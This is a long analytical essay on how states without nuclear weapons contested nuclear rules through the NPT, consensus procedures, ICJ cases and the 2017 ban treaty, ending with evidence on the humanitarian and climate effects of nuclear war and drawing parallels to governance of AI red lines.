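# The Humanitarian Initiative and the Nuclear Ban Treaty: How States Without Nuclear Weapons Contested the Rules, and What Their Record Predicts for AI Red Lines

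## Who has nuclear weapons and who makes the rules about them

In 2010, a group of governments, the Red Cross and civil-society organisations began the humanitarian initiative, a campaign to judge nuclear weapons by their effects on people. It led in 2017 to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, which 74 states had ratified by March 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). No country with nuclear weapons has joined. Most of the campaign's supporters were states that had no nuclear weapons and didn't plan to acquire them. They faced the question of what states can do about a catastrophic risk that others create and control, which some governments now also face over artificial intelligence.

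### The nine, and the states they protect

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. These are called nuclear-armed states, or possessors, and the other 180 or so states are non-possessors. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimated that there were 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia own almost 86 per cent of the total, and the other seven states own some 1,700 warheads between them. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

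Some states without nuclear weapons, called umbrella states, depend on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. The ally signals that it might respond with nuclear weapons if they are attacked. Japan, South Korea and most members of NATO depend on the United States in this way. In a few NATO countries, the United States also keeps nuclear bombs at bases, and the host country's air force trains to deliver them, a practice called nuclear sharing.

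Umbrella states complicate the division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. They have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would hurt them as much as anyone, yet their governments count the weapons as part of their security and defend them. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that several Western European governments worked hard to defend nuclear sharing as lawful. States can also join this group, as Finland and Sweden did after decades as non-aligned supporters of disarmament. Tytti Erasto, a SIPRI researcher, told the German broadcaster DW that the two countries' nuclear policies had changed drastically since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and their entry into NATO.

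### The bargain of 1968

Almost every state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the treaty's short text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

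The Non-Proliferation Treaty sorts states into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its arsenal, and Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are in the same position. The other parties cannot outvote the five to change the definition, because an amendment under Article VIII needs a majority of all the parties that includes every nuclear-weapon state.

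Under Article II, members outside the five promise not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from anyone else. Under Article III, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material to check that none of it goes into bombs. The five promise in Article I not to hand over weapons or help others build them, but the treaty does not oblige them to accept inspections.

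In exchange, the non-nuclear states get access to civilian technology and a promise about disarmament. Article IV affirms their right to nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how. Article VI contains the disarmament promise, and much of the anger behind the humanitarian initiative stems from it.

Article VI, a single sentence, commits every party, not only the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. It sets no deadline for disarming and no interim targets, and it provides for no inspectors. Article III, by contrast, gives the non-nuclear states a timetable. The original members had to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into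 force, and each agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks.

Lawyers have not settled how much Article VI demands. Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*, calls it perhaps the most ambiguous provision of the treaty and notes that it was included despite resistance from the nuclear-weapon states. The chapter *The Meaning of Article VI* also starts from the position that the nature and exact scope of the duty are uncertain. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore say that it complies as long as it is willing to talk, and a critic can reply that half a century of talks without a disarmament treaty is hardly good faith. Foley, one of the critics, says that in practice the five nuclear-weapon states decide how and when they disarm.

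### What the non-possessors gave up in 1995

Both superpowers had wanted a permanent treaty in the 1960s, but Italy, Switzerland and others refused to commit permanently without firmer guarantees that the states with nuclear weapons would disarm. Under the compromise, Article X, a conference would decide after 25 years, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. In *A subtle call to greatness*, a history of the extension, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025) describe the clause as a source of bargaining power for the non-nuclear states, because the five nuclear powers would have to give them a reason to renew the treaty if they wanted it to last.

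Several options in 1995 would have preserved that bargaining power. Indonesia argued for rolling periods of 25 years, Nigeria for one fixed term, and Venezuela for five more years. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes another option, from a legal analysis that South Africa prepared before the conference. On this reading of Article X, the treaty could run forever in successive periods, provided that the parties voted for each new one. Several delegations liked the idea, and many people mistook it for South Africa's own policy, but South Africa went on to support indefinite extension.

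On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely, without a vote, because it was clear to everyone that a majority supported it. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes what the doubters got in return. A Canadian ambassador summed up the aim as "permanence with accountability". Review conferences, held every five years, would have fuller preparatory meetings and would consider future steps as well as past results. A list of "principles and objectives" called for a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, negotiations on a treaty to stop the production of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in warheads), and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The Arab states got a resolution endorsing a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

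Accounts differ on whether the trade was fair. Dhanapala (2000), who had presided over the conference, described the result as an integrated and politically binding package. Craig and colleagues think that the United States won almost outright and gave unenforceable promises in return. They also show how hard it lobbied for this result. President Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and Mexico, and his secretary of state reminded the Mexicans of a recent American rescue of their economy. Article X required a majority of all parties, not just those present, so the US Department of Energy paid to fly in a delegate from Palau.

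Later events mostly support the harsher reading. The extension is permanent, but the test-ban treaty that states finished in 1996 has never entered into force, and negotiations on fissile material have not started.

Many non-possessors had worried about this. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the negotiations, wrote that these states saw the five-yearly reviews and a periodic decision on extension as their only leverage over the nuclear-weapon states. After 1995 they kept only the reviews. The leverage they lost was probably real, but weaker than Article X makes it look. Carrying out the threat to end the treaty would have hurt them too, because the treaty keeps their own neighbours from building bombs. And the American position, which the later head of the US extension effort had first set out in 1989, was that the treaty would continue if the conference failed to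 agree.

### How one state can stop a text

That left the review conferences, where non-possessors faced the consensus rule. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe consensus as the absence of a formal objection. A government can let a text pass and put its reservations on the record, but a single formal objection can stop it.

The written rules of the NPT review conferences do not require consensus. Under Rule 28 of the draft rules of procedure for 2026, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, delegates must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and tries again. After that, two-thirds of the states voting can adopt the text, provided they are also a majority of the states taking part. Only five of the treaty's about 190 members are recognised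 possessors, so the non-possessors could in principle outvote them.

No review conference has ever adopted a decision that way. Ebo and Prizeman report that most states think an outcome without consensus would be politically weak. On disarmament the reason is clear, since only the states with warheads can dismantle them. The veto at review conferences therefore rests partly on custom, which states can abandon if enough of them lose patience with it, and partly on this dependence on the possessors, which is much harder to get around.

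Only four review conferences have produced a consensus final document, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, according to *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026). The United States blocked the text in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces had occupied. The 2026 conference also ended without an agreed text.

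States without nuclear weapons also block agreement. The 1990 NPT review conference broke down over a test ban when the United States insisted on qualifying words about "step-by-step negotiations" and a non-aligned group led by Mexico rejected them. But a failed conference changes nothing, which suits a state with an arsenal better than a state that wants the arsenal gone, whichever side objected.

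Much of the veto's effect comes earlier, during drafting. Negotiators who need every government's consent remove whatever a state with nuclear weapons won't accept, and Hartwell and Spilman warn that the remaining text can be so weak that states feel free to ignore it. Even strong language may not last. In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, but five years later the US delegation was unwilling to treat them as the starting point for new talks. Most governments, especially the nuclear-weapon states, do not regard these documents as legally binding.

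The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states are supposed to negotiate new treaties, is stricter. Consensus is a formal rule there, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1978, and it covers procedure as well as substance. Members need consensus on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything, so a state that dislikes a proposed treaty can block it by objecting to the agenda, without arguing about its clauses. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years, and its members acknowledged the "longstanding impasse" in their decision on the work for 2022, which is also in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' collection.

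The fissile material treaty stalled in the Conference on Disarmament. Pacific Forum explains that Pakistan considers the proposal discriminatory because it would stop future production but leave existing stocks alone. Western delegates have blamed Pakistan for the deadlock. In a speech reported by the newspaper Dawn, its ambassador, Zamir Akram, replied that the members had no consensus on negotiating nuclear disarmament either, and asked why one country should be singled out. He had a point, because the consensus rule allows states to hide behind the one delegation that objects openly, as Ebo and Prizeman observe. When members discussed reform in 2013, Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts* listed the United States, Russia and India alongside Pakistan among those worried about any reinterpretation of the rule.

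When the Conference on Disarmament cannot agree on a treaty, states can take the text to the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. Australia did this with the test-ban treaty in 1996, and the Assembly adopted it over India's opposition. Australia and Russia both insisted that this should not set a precedent, but two decades later the ban treaty's supporters also chose a forum that allowed voting. A majority can adopt a treaty this way, but it cannot make a state with nuclear weapons sign.

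### The same problem in AI

AI also has a small group of rule-makers, mainly the frontier AI developers (the companies and state bodies that build the most capable models) and their home governments. An AI red line is a limit that nobody is ever supposed to cross, either on what AI systems may do or on which systems anyone may build. A capability threshold is a level of measured AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards or a halt. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives an example in which developers would stop training a large model if its offensive cyber capabilities reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. Most countries are non-developing states, which have no frontier developer on their soil but could still be harmed by an AI accident or attack that starts elsewhere. Researchers consult the nuclear record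 because it holds most of the world's experience of negotiating and checking ambitious limits on a dangerous technology. Baker uses it to study inspections, and cautions that states will probably accept less intrusion and expense for AI while they give its security a low priority. For non-developing states, the relevant part is the experience of the non-possessors, who have spent more than fifty years trying to influence weapons they do not own. The comparison is far from perfect, because inspectors can count warheads, whereas a capability threshold depends on a test that somebody has to design, and whoever designs it has considerable control over where the line falls.

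## The theory: why non-possessors claim a say, and how a ban without possessors is meant to work

Supporters of the humanitarian initiative argue that states without nuclear weapons have a right to a say over the danger the weapons create. They also predict that a treaty banning the weapons will in time change what the possessors do, even if none of them signs it. Either claim could be right without the other, since non-possessors might be entitled to judge the risk but have no way to reduce it, and a ban might put useful pressure on possessors even if the states that created it had no special right to apply that pressure.

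### The argument for standing

Standing is a recognised right to take part in deciding a question, and here the question is how much risk of nuclear catastrophe is acceptable. *Protecting humanity from the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, contains most of the ingredients: the consequences would reach all humanity, the risk is high, and nobody could meet the needs of the victims. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

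1. A nuclear war would seriously harm people in countries that took no part in it.
2. No state or relief organisation could cope with the consequences, so prevention is the only protection.
3. As long as the weapons exist, the probability of their use is above zero.
4. People whom others expose to a grave risk, and who cannot protect themselves from it, are entitled to a say in whether it is acceptable.
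5. Therefore non-possessors are entitled to a say in whether the risk from nuclear weapons is acceptable.

The claim about harm to bystanders does not hold for every possible use. The International Court of Justice (1996) quoted Britain's example of a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas or at troops in a sparsely populated area, which might kill comparatively few civilians. But the supporters' argument requires only that some of the wars the possessors prepare for would reach outsiders, and that a limited exchange could grow into one of them.

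The premise about relief rules out the reply that exposed countries should protect themselves with shelters and food reserves, as they do for earthquakes. It is probably the least disputed of the four premises.

The risk of nuclear war is never zero, but that is a weak argument because almost nothing carries zero risk. Even a world that had abolished nuclear weapons would carry some, because states could rebuild them. The important questions are how large the risk is and how long it lasts. As an illustration, a constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in a century, while 0.1 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the real risk.

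The non-possessors' case depends mostly on the moral principle that those exposed to a danger have a right to a say over it. The principle has some precedent in environmental law, where states accept a duty not to damage their neighbours' territory. A critic can object that it is too broad, because every country that burns coal or runs a reactor near a border exposes foreigners to harm, and nobody thinks the foreigners should run its energy policy. Supporters can answer that the principle covers only grave risks from which people cannot protect themselves, and that a say is less than a veto. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves "a say" vague. It could mean a right to speak, which possessors can grant without giving anything up, or a right to outvote them, which they will not grant.

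The argument also gives standing to the umbrella states, whose governments judge the risk worth bearing for the protection. Standing alone therefore doesn't justify a ban. Supporters must separately argue that the risk is unacceptable, and they often conflate the two arguments. On 4 December 2026, for example, at their first review conference, the ban treaty's members declared nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state" and in the same text dismissed deterrence as a "fallacy", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

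None of the premises is specific to nuclear weapons, so a state that does not develop AI could make the same argument about AI. As with nuclear weapons, having a say would not guarantee it the verdict it wants.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

Non-possessors had put versions of these claims to judges long before 2010. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can give UN bodies advisory opinions, which are legal advice that does not bind states. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) recounts how the World Court Project, a coalition of lawyers, doctors and peace groups, campaigned for an opinion on nuclear weapons. The World Health Organization asked for one in 1993, but the Court found that it lacked jurisdiction to answer. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons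 was "in any circumstance permitted under international law".

In one practical sense, non-possessors had standing at the International Court of Justice, because any state entitled to appear before the Court could submit its views. The official text of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists 28 states that did so in writing, including Nauru, Samoa, Lesotho and the Solomon Islands as well as the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

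Some states argued that environmental law makes any use of nuclear weapons unlawful because the effects would cross borders. The judges agreed that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries, but they did not accept that the drafters of environmental treaties had meant to take away a state's right to defend itself. A state must consider environmental damage when it judges whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, but the damage does not rule the attack out.

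Nauru's argument came closer to the claim of standing. Nauru argued that the law of neutrality, which protects countries that stay out of a war, forbids damaging a neutral country with a weapon used elsewhere, just as it forbids invading one. The Court held that neutrality applies in all international wars, whatever the weapon, but did not decide whether it prohibits weapons whose effects spread.

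The judges were much bolder about the facts. They wrote that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time" and that the weapons could destroy all civilisation. Some states argued that the danger of escalation was so great that no nuclear attack could be proportionate. The Court declined to estimate that danger but told states to bear it in mind.

The judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and found by eleven votes to three that no comprehensive rule prohibits it. They split seven to seven on the paragraph that has drawn the most attention, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui used his casting vote to adopt it. In that paragraph, the Court said that nuclear threat or use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not conclude definitively whether either would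 be lawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" with a state's survival at stake.

The tie makes the judges look more evenly divided over legality than they were. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, Shahabuddeen (1996) accepted the general finding, apart from a reservation about the word "generally", but voted against the paragraph because of the exception for survival. Weeramantry and Koroma also voted against it, and the three of them cast the only votes against the finding that no comprehensive prohibition exists. So three of the seven votes against the paragraph seem to have come from judges who found it too lenient.

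The Court left other questions undecided besides the survival case. The judges said they could not rule on whether small, "clean" nuclear strikes would be lawful, because the states defending them had not described the precise circumstances that would justify one or shown that it would not escalate. They also could not conclude with certainty that every use would break the law. They expressly refused to rule on the policy of deterrence, but said they could not ignore a practice that many states followed.

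The judges' reasoning about customary law matters most for the later ban campaign. Custom arises from what states do, together with *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires it. Non-possessors pointed to General Assembly resolutions going back to 1961 that declared nuclear use illegal. The judges saw an emerging legal belief in these resolutions, but found that the many negative votes and abstentions, and the continued practice of deterrence, kept it from becoming law. On this reasoning, non-possessors cannot create a custom simply by outvoting the states that rely on the weapons.

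The Court did side with them outright on one point, holding unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. That is a much firmer reading of Article VI of the NPT than the view that willingness to talk is enough. The judges added that any realistic search for disarmament "necessitates the co-operation of all States". This in effect recognises that every state has a part in negotiating disarmament, but it doesn't settle who may decide how much risk is acceptable until the negotiations succeed.

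### The Marshall Islands cases

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate by filing cases against all nine possessors. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and did not consent to be sued.

The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 without considering whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports that the judges split eight to eight in the British case, which President Ronny Abraham decided with his casting vote, and nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. A second vote in the British case, on whether the Court could proceed to the merits, went nine to seven against the Marshall Islands.

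The Court's reason was that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued. According to a summary of the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), a dispute exists only if the respondent knew, or could not have failed to know, that the other side opposed its position. The islands relied partly on a speech at a conference on humanitarian consequences in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, where their delegate said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority replied that Britain had not attended, that the conference was not specifically about disarmament negotiations, and that the speech did not identify what Britain had done wrong. It also ruled that a state cannot create the missing dispute by filing the case.

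Vice-President Yusuf, dissenting, objected that the majority had made the respondent's awareness a new precondition. Abraham said he had reservations about the earlier decisions behind the test but felt bound by them. All eight judges who upheld Britain's objection came from nuclear-armed or umbrella states. That pattern alone can't show bias, and judges from Australia and Slovakia, which also rely on American weapons for protection, voted the other way. Bedjaoui, who had cast the deciding vote in 1996, also dissented, as an ad hoc judge.

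The judgment is weak evidence against the argument for standing, because the majority never ruled on that argument. The majority also acknowledged that the islands had "special reasons for concern" because of the tests. A future claimant could fix the defect by writing to a particular government and naming the obligation and the breach. But the cases show that exposure to harm counts for little in procedure. A country with about as strong a claim as any could not get a hearing on the merits, and a possessor's absence from a meeting had counted in the possessor's favour.

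### How prohibition is supposed to reach states that never sign

Non-possessors could write a treaty without a judge's permission or a possessor's vote. What takes more explaining is why the possessors would care.

The theory begins with a change in how governments talk about nuclear weapons. *Viewing nuclear weapons through a humanitarian lens*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes looking at the use of weapons in terms of its human impact, out of concern for civilians and for soldiers who suffer unnecessarily. Researchers call this humanitarian reframing, and *Humanitarian reframing of nuclear weapons and the logic of a ban* (Borrie, 2014) tied it to the case for prohibition. Ritchie (2022) traces the process to the late 2000s and treats the ban treaty as its culmination. Once governments see nuclear weapons chiefly as a cause of mass suffering, it looks odd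 that international law bans chemical and biological weapons but has no equivalent rule for nuclear ones.

A treaty supplies the rule, and stigmatisation is meant to follow, discrediting the weapon so thoroughly that a state loses reputation, money or allies' support by having it. Sauer and Reveraert (2018) examine whether the treaty can do this. They quote Beatrice Fihn of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of civil-society groups, who expected a ban to make it harder for nuclear-armed states to justify having the weapons and planning to use them. E-IR, an international relations website, reports that ICAN's leaders knew the academic literature on stigma and set out to cast nuclear weapons as pariah weapons.

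The ban is meant to put pressure on the possessors mostly through third parties. An umbrella state might refuse to host an ally's weapons or to help plan their use. Banks and pension funds might stop financing the companies that build missiles and warheads, and voters might turn against governments that spend heavily on them. As the weapons became more expensive and embarrassing to keep, the possessors would rely on them less and eventually give them up.

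Political scientists use a general model of how such norms spread to explain when this might work. In the first stage, campaigners persuade a critical mass of states. A tipping point follows, after which other states join quickly because they want to gain legitimacy, fit in or be well thought of. Finally the norm becomes so familiar that nobody debates it. Women's suffrage is the standard example. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty states to adopt it, and then about 48 more did so in two decades.

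Norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted them. The ban treaty, with 74 ratifications, has passed that threshold, but a third is roughly a minimum, and it also matters which states adopt the norm. In the model, a state is critical if the norm's purpose would fail without it. For nuclear disarmament, the critical states are plainly the possessors, and none of them has joined the ban.

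Supporters also see a legal route, according to *On Theories of Change* (Williams, 2026). The new norm would eventually change customary law, which binds even states that never signed the treaty. But in the 1996 opinion, the judges found that the practice of deterrence was holding back a customary ban. The possessors and their allies would therefore have to start abandoning deterrence, mainly because of stigma, before customary law could help to make them abandon it.

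### Resistance to a hierarchy

Ritchie and Egeland's *The Diplomacy of Resistance* (2018) describes the humanitarian initiative as collective resistance to an order that lets a few states keep nuclear weapons and polices everyone else. It distinguishes four kinds of power, using a scheme borrowed from two other scholars. Compulsory power is direct control, as when one state threatens or invades another. Institutional power works through rules. The paper's main example is the NPT, which has helped five states make their own nuclear weapons seem legitimate and everyone else's illegitimate. Structural power comes from position, such as a permanent seat on the Security Council. Productive power shapes what people regard as common sense, including the widespread belief that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace since 1945.

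Non-possessors are weak in most of these respects. Ritchie and Egeland think this weakness explains the campaign's methods. In their view, a weak coalition does best where numbers and arguments count, so the campaign changed the subject from state security to human consequences and worked through UN institutions. They also think the campaign has achieved something once possessors can no longer take deterrence for granted in debate, even if they haven't dismantled any warheads.

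That is a fair description of what many diplomats wanted, but it is hard to test. Ritchie and Egeland themselves say that "resistance" is a category researchers apply, and some participants might not recognise it. If every angry reply from a possessor counts as proof that the challenge hurt, nothing could count against the theory.

Sympathetic scholars also have doubts about the stigma theory. Considine (2019), in *Contests of legitimacy and value*, argues that nuclear weapons are embedded in structures of legitimacy and value that earlier bans did not have to overcome. She thinks the ban's supporters would need to challenge those structures, and the institutions of nuclear governance, more strongly than they have been willing to. This is a serious problem for a campaign whose members also defend the NPT, which divides states into two classes.

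The adoption of the treaty does not show that the possessors have changed. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist quoted in UMass Amherst's *Charli Carpenter Writes About the Movement Against Nuclear Weapons* (2024), credits reframing with a crucial role in the negotiations and with weakening the weapons' symbolic power. The success of the negotiations supports her first claim, but whether the weapons have lost symbolic power in the possessor states is a separate question. Borrie, Spies and Wan, who studied how far reframing accounts for the treaty, also point to limits in the models that explain new norms through networks of campaigners.

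### The objection from deterrence

Critics of a ban say nuclear weapons prevent wars. Williams describes the view of the possessors and their allies as a rival theory of change. In this view, states keep nuclear weapons to deter attack, and whether a state needs them depends on the threats it faces, so security has to improve before states can disarm. Relations improve, military planners find they can manage with fewer weapons, governments negotiate verified cuts, and the process repeats. Possessors call this the step-by-step approach, although Williams thinks the last step to zero would need a sudden transformation, perhaps after a major war or crisis. The Cold War gives the theory some support, since the superpowers reached arms-control agreements mainly when relations were good. If the theory is correct, a ban wrongly puts disarmament before security, and disarming too early could cause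 the wars that campaigners fear.

The dispute is about how two risks compare. Suppose nuclear weapons lower the yearly probability of a major conventional war by *r*, and such a war would kill *C* people. Suppose also that keeping the weapons creates a yearly probability *p* of a nuclear war that would kill *N*. Counting only expected deaths, the weapons are worth keeping if *r* × *C* is greater than *p* × *N*. If a nuclear war would kill twenty times as many people as a conventional one, the weapons are worth keeping only if they prevent more than twenty conventional wars for each nuclear war they cause.

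The long peace among the great powers is weaker evidence about *p* than deterrence's defenders suppose. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war. Even at 3.6 per cent a year, it would have had one chance in twenty. We can't tell from the historical record whether the system is safe or is dangerous and has been lucky. Some of deterrence's defenders half conceded this in 1996, when they told the Court that nobody had used the weapons since 1945 because the circumstances that might justify it had "fortunately not arisen". But the same uncertainty applies to *r*, so campaigners who call deterrence a fallacy don't know, as they claim to, that it prevents little.

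The argument for standing holds up better against this objection than the ban does. If both *p* and *r* are unknown, and outsiders would suffer some of the harm from a mistake, the possessors' estimate shouldn't automatically settle the matter. But outsiders also benefit from the absence of great-power war, and an honest non-possessor has to count that benefit. Some non-possessors, the umbrella states, do count it and conclude that the weapons should stay.

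### Democracies and the NPT

The next objection is that the stigma falls mainly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby parliaments, sue ministries and embarrass pension funds in Britain or the Netherlands, but can do very little of this in Russia, China or North Korea. Williams calls the treaty's approach to targeting democracies "tone-deaf" at a time when authoritarian states are cooperating more closely. The worry is that the campaign could partly succeed, weakening NATO's nuclear arrangements but not Russia's. A critic can therefore consistently believe that the ban will never bring disarmament and that it is still dangerous.

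Williams notes that the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt, among others, has argued against this charge. The treaty's prohibitions are the same for every member, and supporters can add that autocracies also want a good reputation abroad, particularly among the African, Asian and Latin American governments that make up much of the ban's support. That is plausible, but foreign governments' opinions exert less pressure than an election. The objection seems merely to describe how stigma normally works. Supporters have a better answer to the claim that they intended the imbalance than to the claim that it will occur.

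Finally, possessors and their allies say that the ban weakens the NPT. *After Oslo* (Borrie and Caughley, 2013) analysed an early form of this complaint, in which the five recognised possessors called humanitarian initiatives a distraction from practical steps. A stronger version is that a rival treaty splits the NPT's members and gives discontented states an alternative to the NPT.

In reply, *Nuclear disarmament and the humanitarian initiative*, by the disarmament group Article 36, points out that the NPT itself treats the human consequences of nuclear war as the reason for disarmament. Article VI of the NPT also obliges every party to pursue negotiations, and a state that joins the ban is still bound by its NPT promise never to build a bomb. These replies answer the claim that the treaties are legally incompatible. They do less to answer the political objection, because many supporters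 do want to end the idea that the NPT entitles five states to their arsenals. The ban threatens that reading of the NPT but not its rules against proliferation.

### What to look for

Stigma theory sets no deadline for results. If change can take eighty years, as in the suffrage example, almost any lack of progress is consistent with the theory. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a friendly statement to the ban treaty's first review conference, credited the treaty with reinforcing norms but said that it had not put adequate pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. Readers can take that as a sign of an early stage or of failure, depending on whether they already accept the theory. The theory's intermediate steps are easier to check than its final outcome.

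| Claim | Signs in its favour | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-possessors are gaining standing | Possessors attend meetings on humanitarian effects and answer questions about risk | They stay away, or attend only where they hold a veto |
| Stigma works through allies | Umbrella states become observers at the ban treaty's meetings, or limit their nuclear role | More states seek nuclear protection or offer to host weapons |
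| Stigma works through money | Investors cite the treaty when they drop weapons makers, and the makers' costs rise | Other investors take their place and production is unaffected |
| Stigma works through publics | Support for joining survives exposure to security arguments and affects votes | Support collapses under counter-argument, or politicians can ignore it |
| Possessors adjust | They cut arsenals, narrow their plans for use or become defensive about both | They expand arsenals and make threats at little cost |
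| Resistance changes the debate | Officials have to defend deterrence against evidence about its human effects | Officials still treat deterrence as self-evident |
| Disarmament follows security | Cuts come after relations improve | Relations improve without cuts, or cuts come while relations are bad |
| The ban presses only democracies | Changes appear only in democracies and their allies | Autocracies change their conduct too |
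| The ban weakens the NPT | Ban members leave the NPT or resist inspections | They stay in and keep accepting inspections |

Defensiveness belongs in the table because scholars of norms treat excuses as evidence of a norm. When American officials explained why they still needed landmines in Korea, they showed that they knew of a growing norm against mines, since otherwise they would have had no need to justify keeping them.

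Nuclear arsenals are the most visible evidence, but they do little to show which theory is right while relations between the great powers are poor. In such a period, the step-by-step theory predicts no disarmament with or without a ban, and the stigma theory allows for a long delay. Better evidence would come from comparing states that face similar threats, such as two NATO members, only one of which moves towards the ban, and from changes that investors or governments explicitly attribute to the treaty.

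## Scientific evidence on the consequences of nuclear war, and who gets to produce it

The argument for standing depends on evidence that relief would fail after a nuclear attack and that the harm would reach countries outside the war. Its supporters presented evidence for both claims at three conferences in 2013 and 2014. Studies of relief found that catastrophe would begin with a single weapon on a single city. Climate studies put the threshold at roughly a hundred weapons or more, and scientists still disagree about whether a war of that size would have much effect on the climate.

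### Relief after one explosion

The Red Cross's view comes partly from experience. Its delegate Marcel Junod reached Hiroshima a month after the bombing with about 15 tonnes of medical supplies, but few hospitals were left to use them in. IPPNW (2026), an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, told the ban treaty's review conference that the bomb had destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals. The second bomb killed some 900 doctors, nurses, professors, students and patients at Nagasaki's university hospital.

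The International Committee of the Red Cross later reviewed what it and other agencies could do after a new nuclear attack. In April 2010 its president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that some countries had some capacity to respond, but there was little international capacity and no realistic, coordinated plan.

*An Illusion of Safety*, a 2014 UNIDIR study, examined how the United Nations would respond to a nuclear attack. It found that humanitarian agencies had little awareness of the problem, and that the UN was unlikely to offer much help in the immediate aftermath, when it would matter most. The agencies normally wait for the affected government to ask for help, and after a nuclear attack that government might barely be functioning. They would also have to decide whether to send staff into fallout while further strikes were possible.

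This is good evidence that relief would be inadequate after an attack on a city. IPPNW goes further and holds that no health system could meaningfully respond to even one detonation. That is probably too strong, because a rich country could save many people after a single explosion by keeping them indoors until the fallout decayed and by treating burn victims in other cities.

The relief studies also contain little about bystander countries, because most of the victims they describe live in the country under attack. Some harm would cross borders through trade and finance. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the American non-profit NTI, warns that even a limited exchange could cause food prices to soar and economies to fail far from any blast. But the main evidence that distant countries would suffer comes from climate science.

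### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast wave then damages buildings and starts more fires. In a densely built city the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. The black carbon, or soot, in the smoke matters most for the climate because it absorbs sunlight. Scientists measure it in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes.

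The soot lasts longer the higher it rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow wash it out fairly quickly, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which makes the soot rise further. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose in this way and travelled around the world. This supports the mechanism, although those fires produced at most 0.02 Tg of soot, or 1/250 of the soot from the smallest war in the main famine study.

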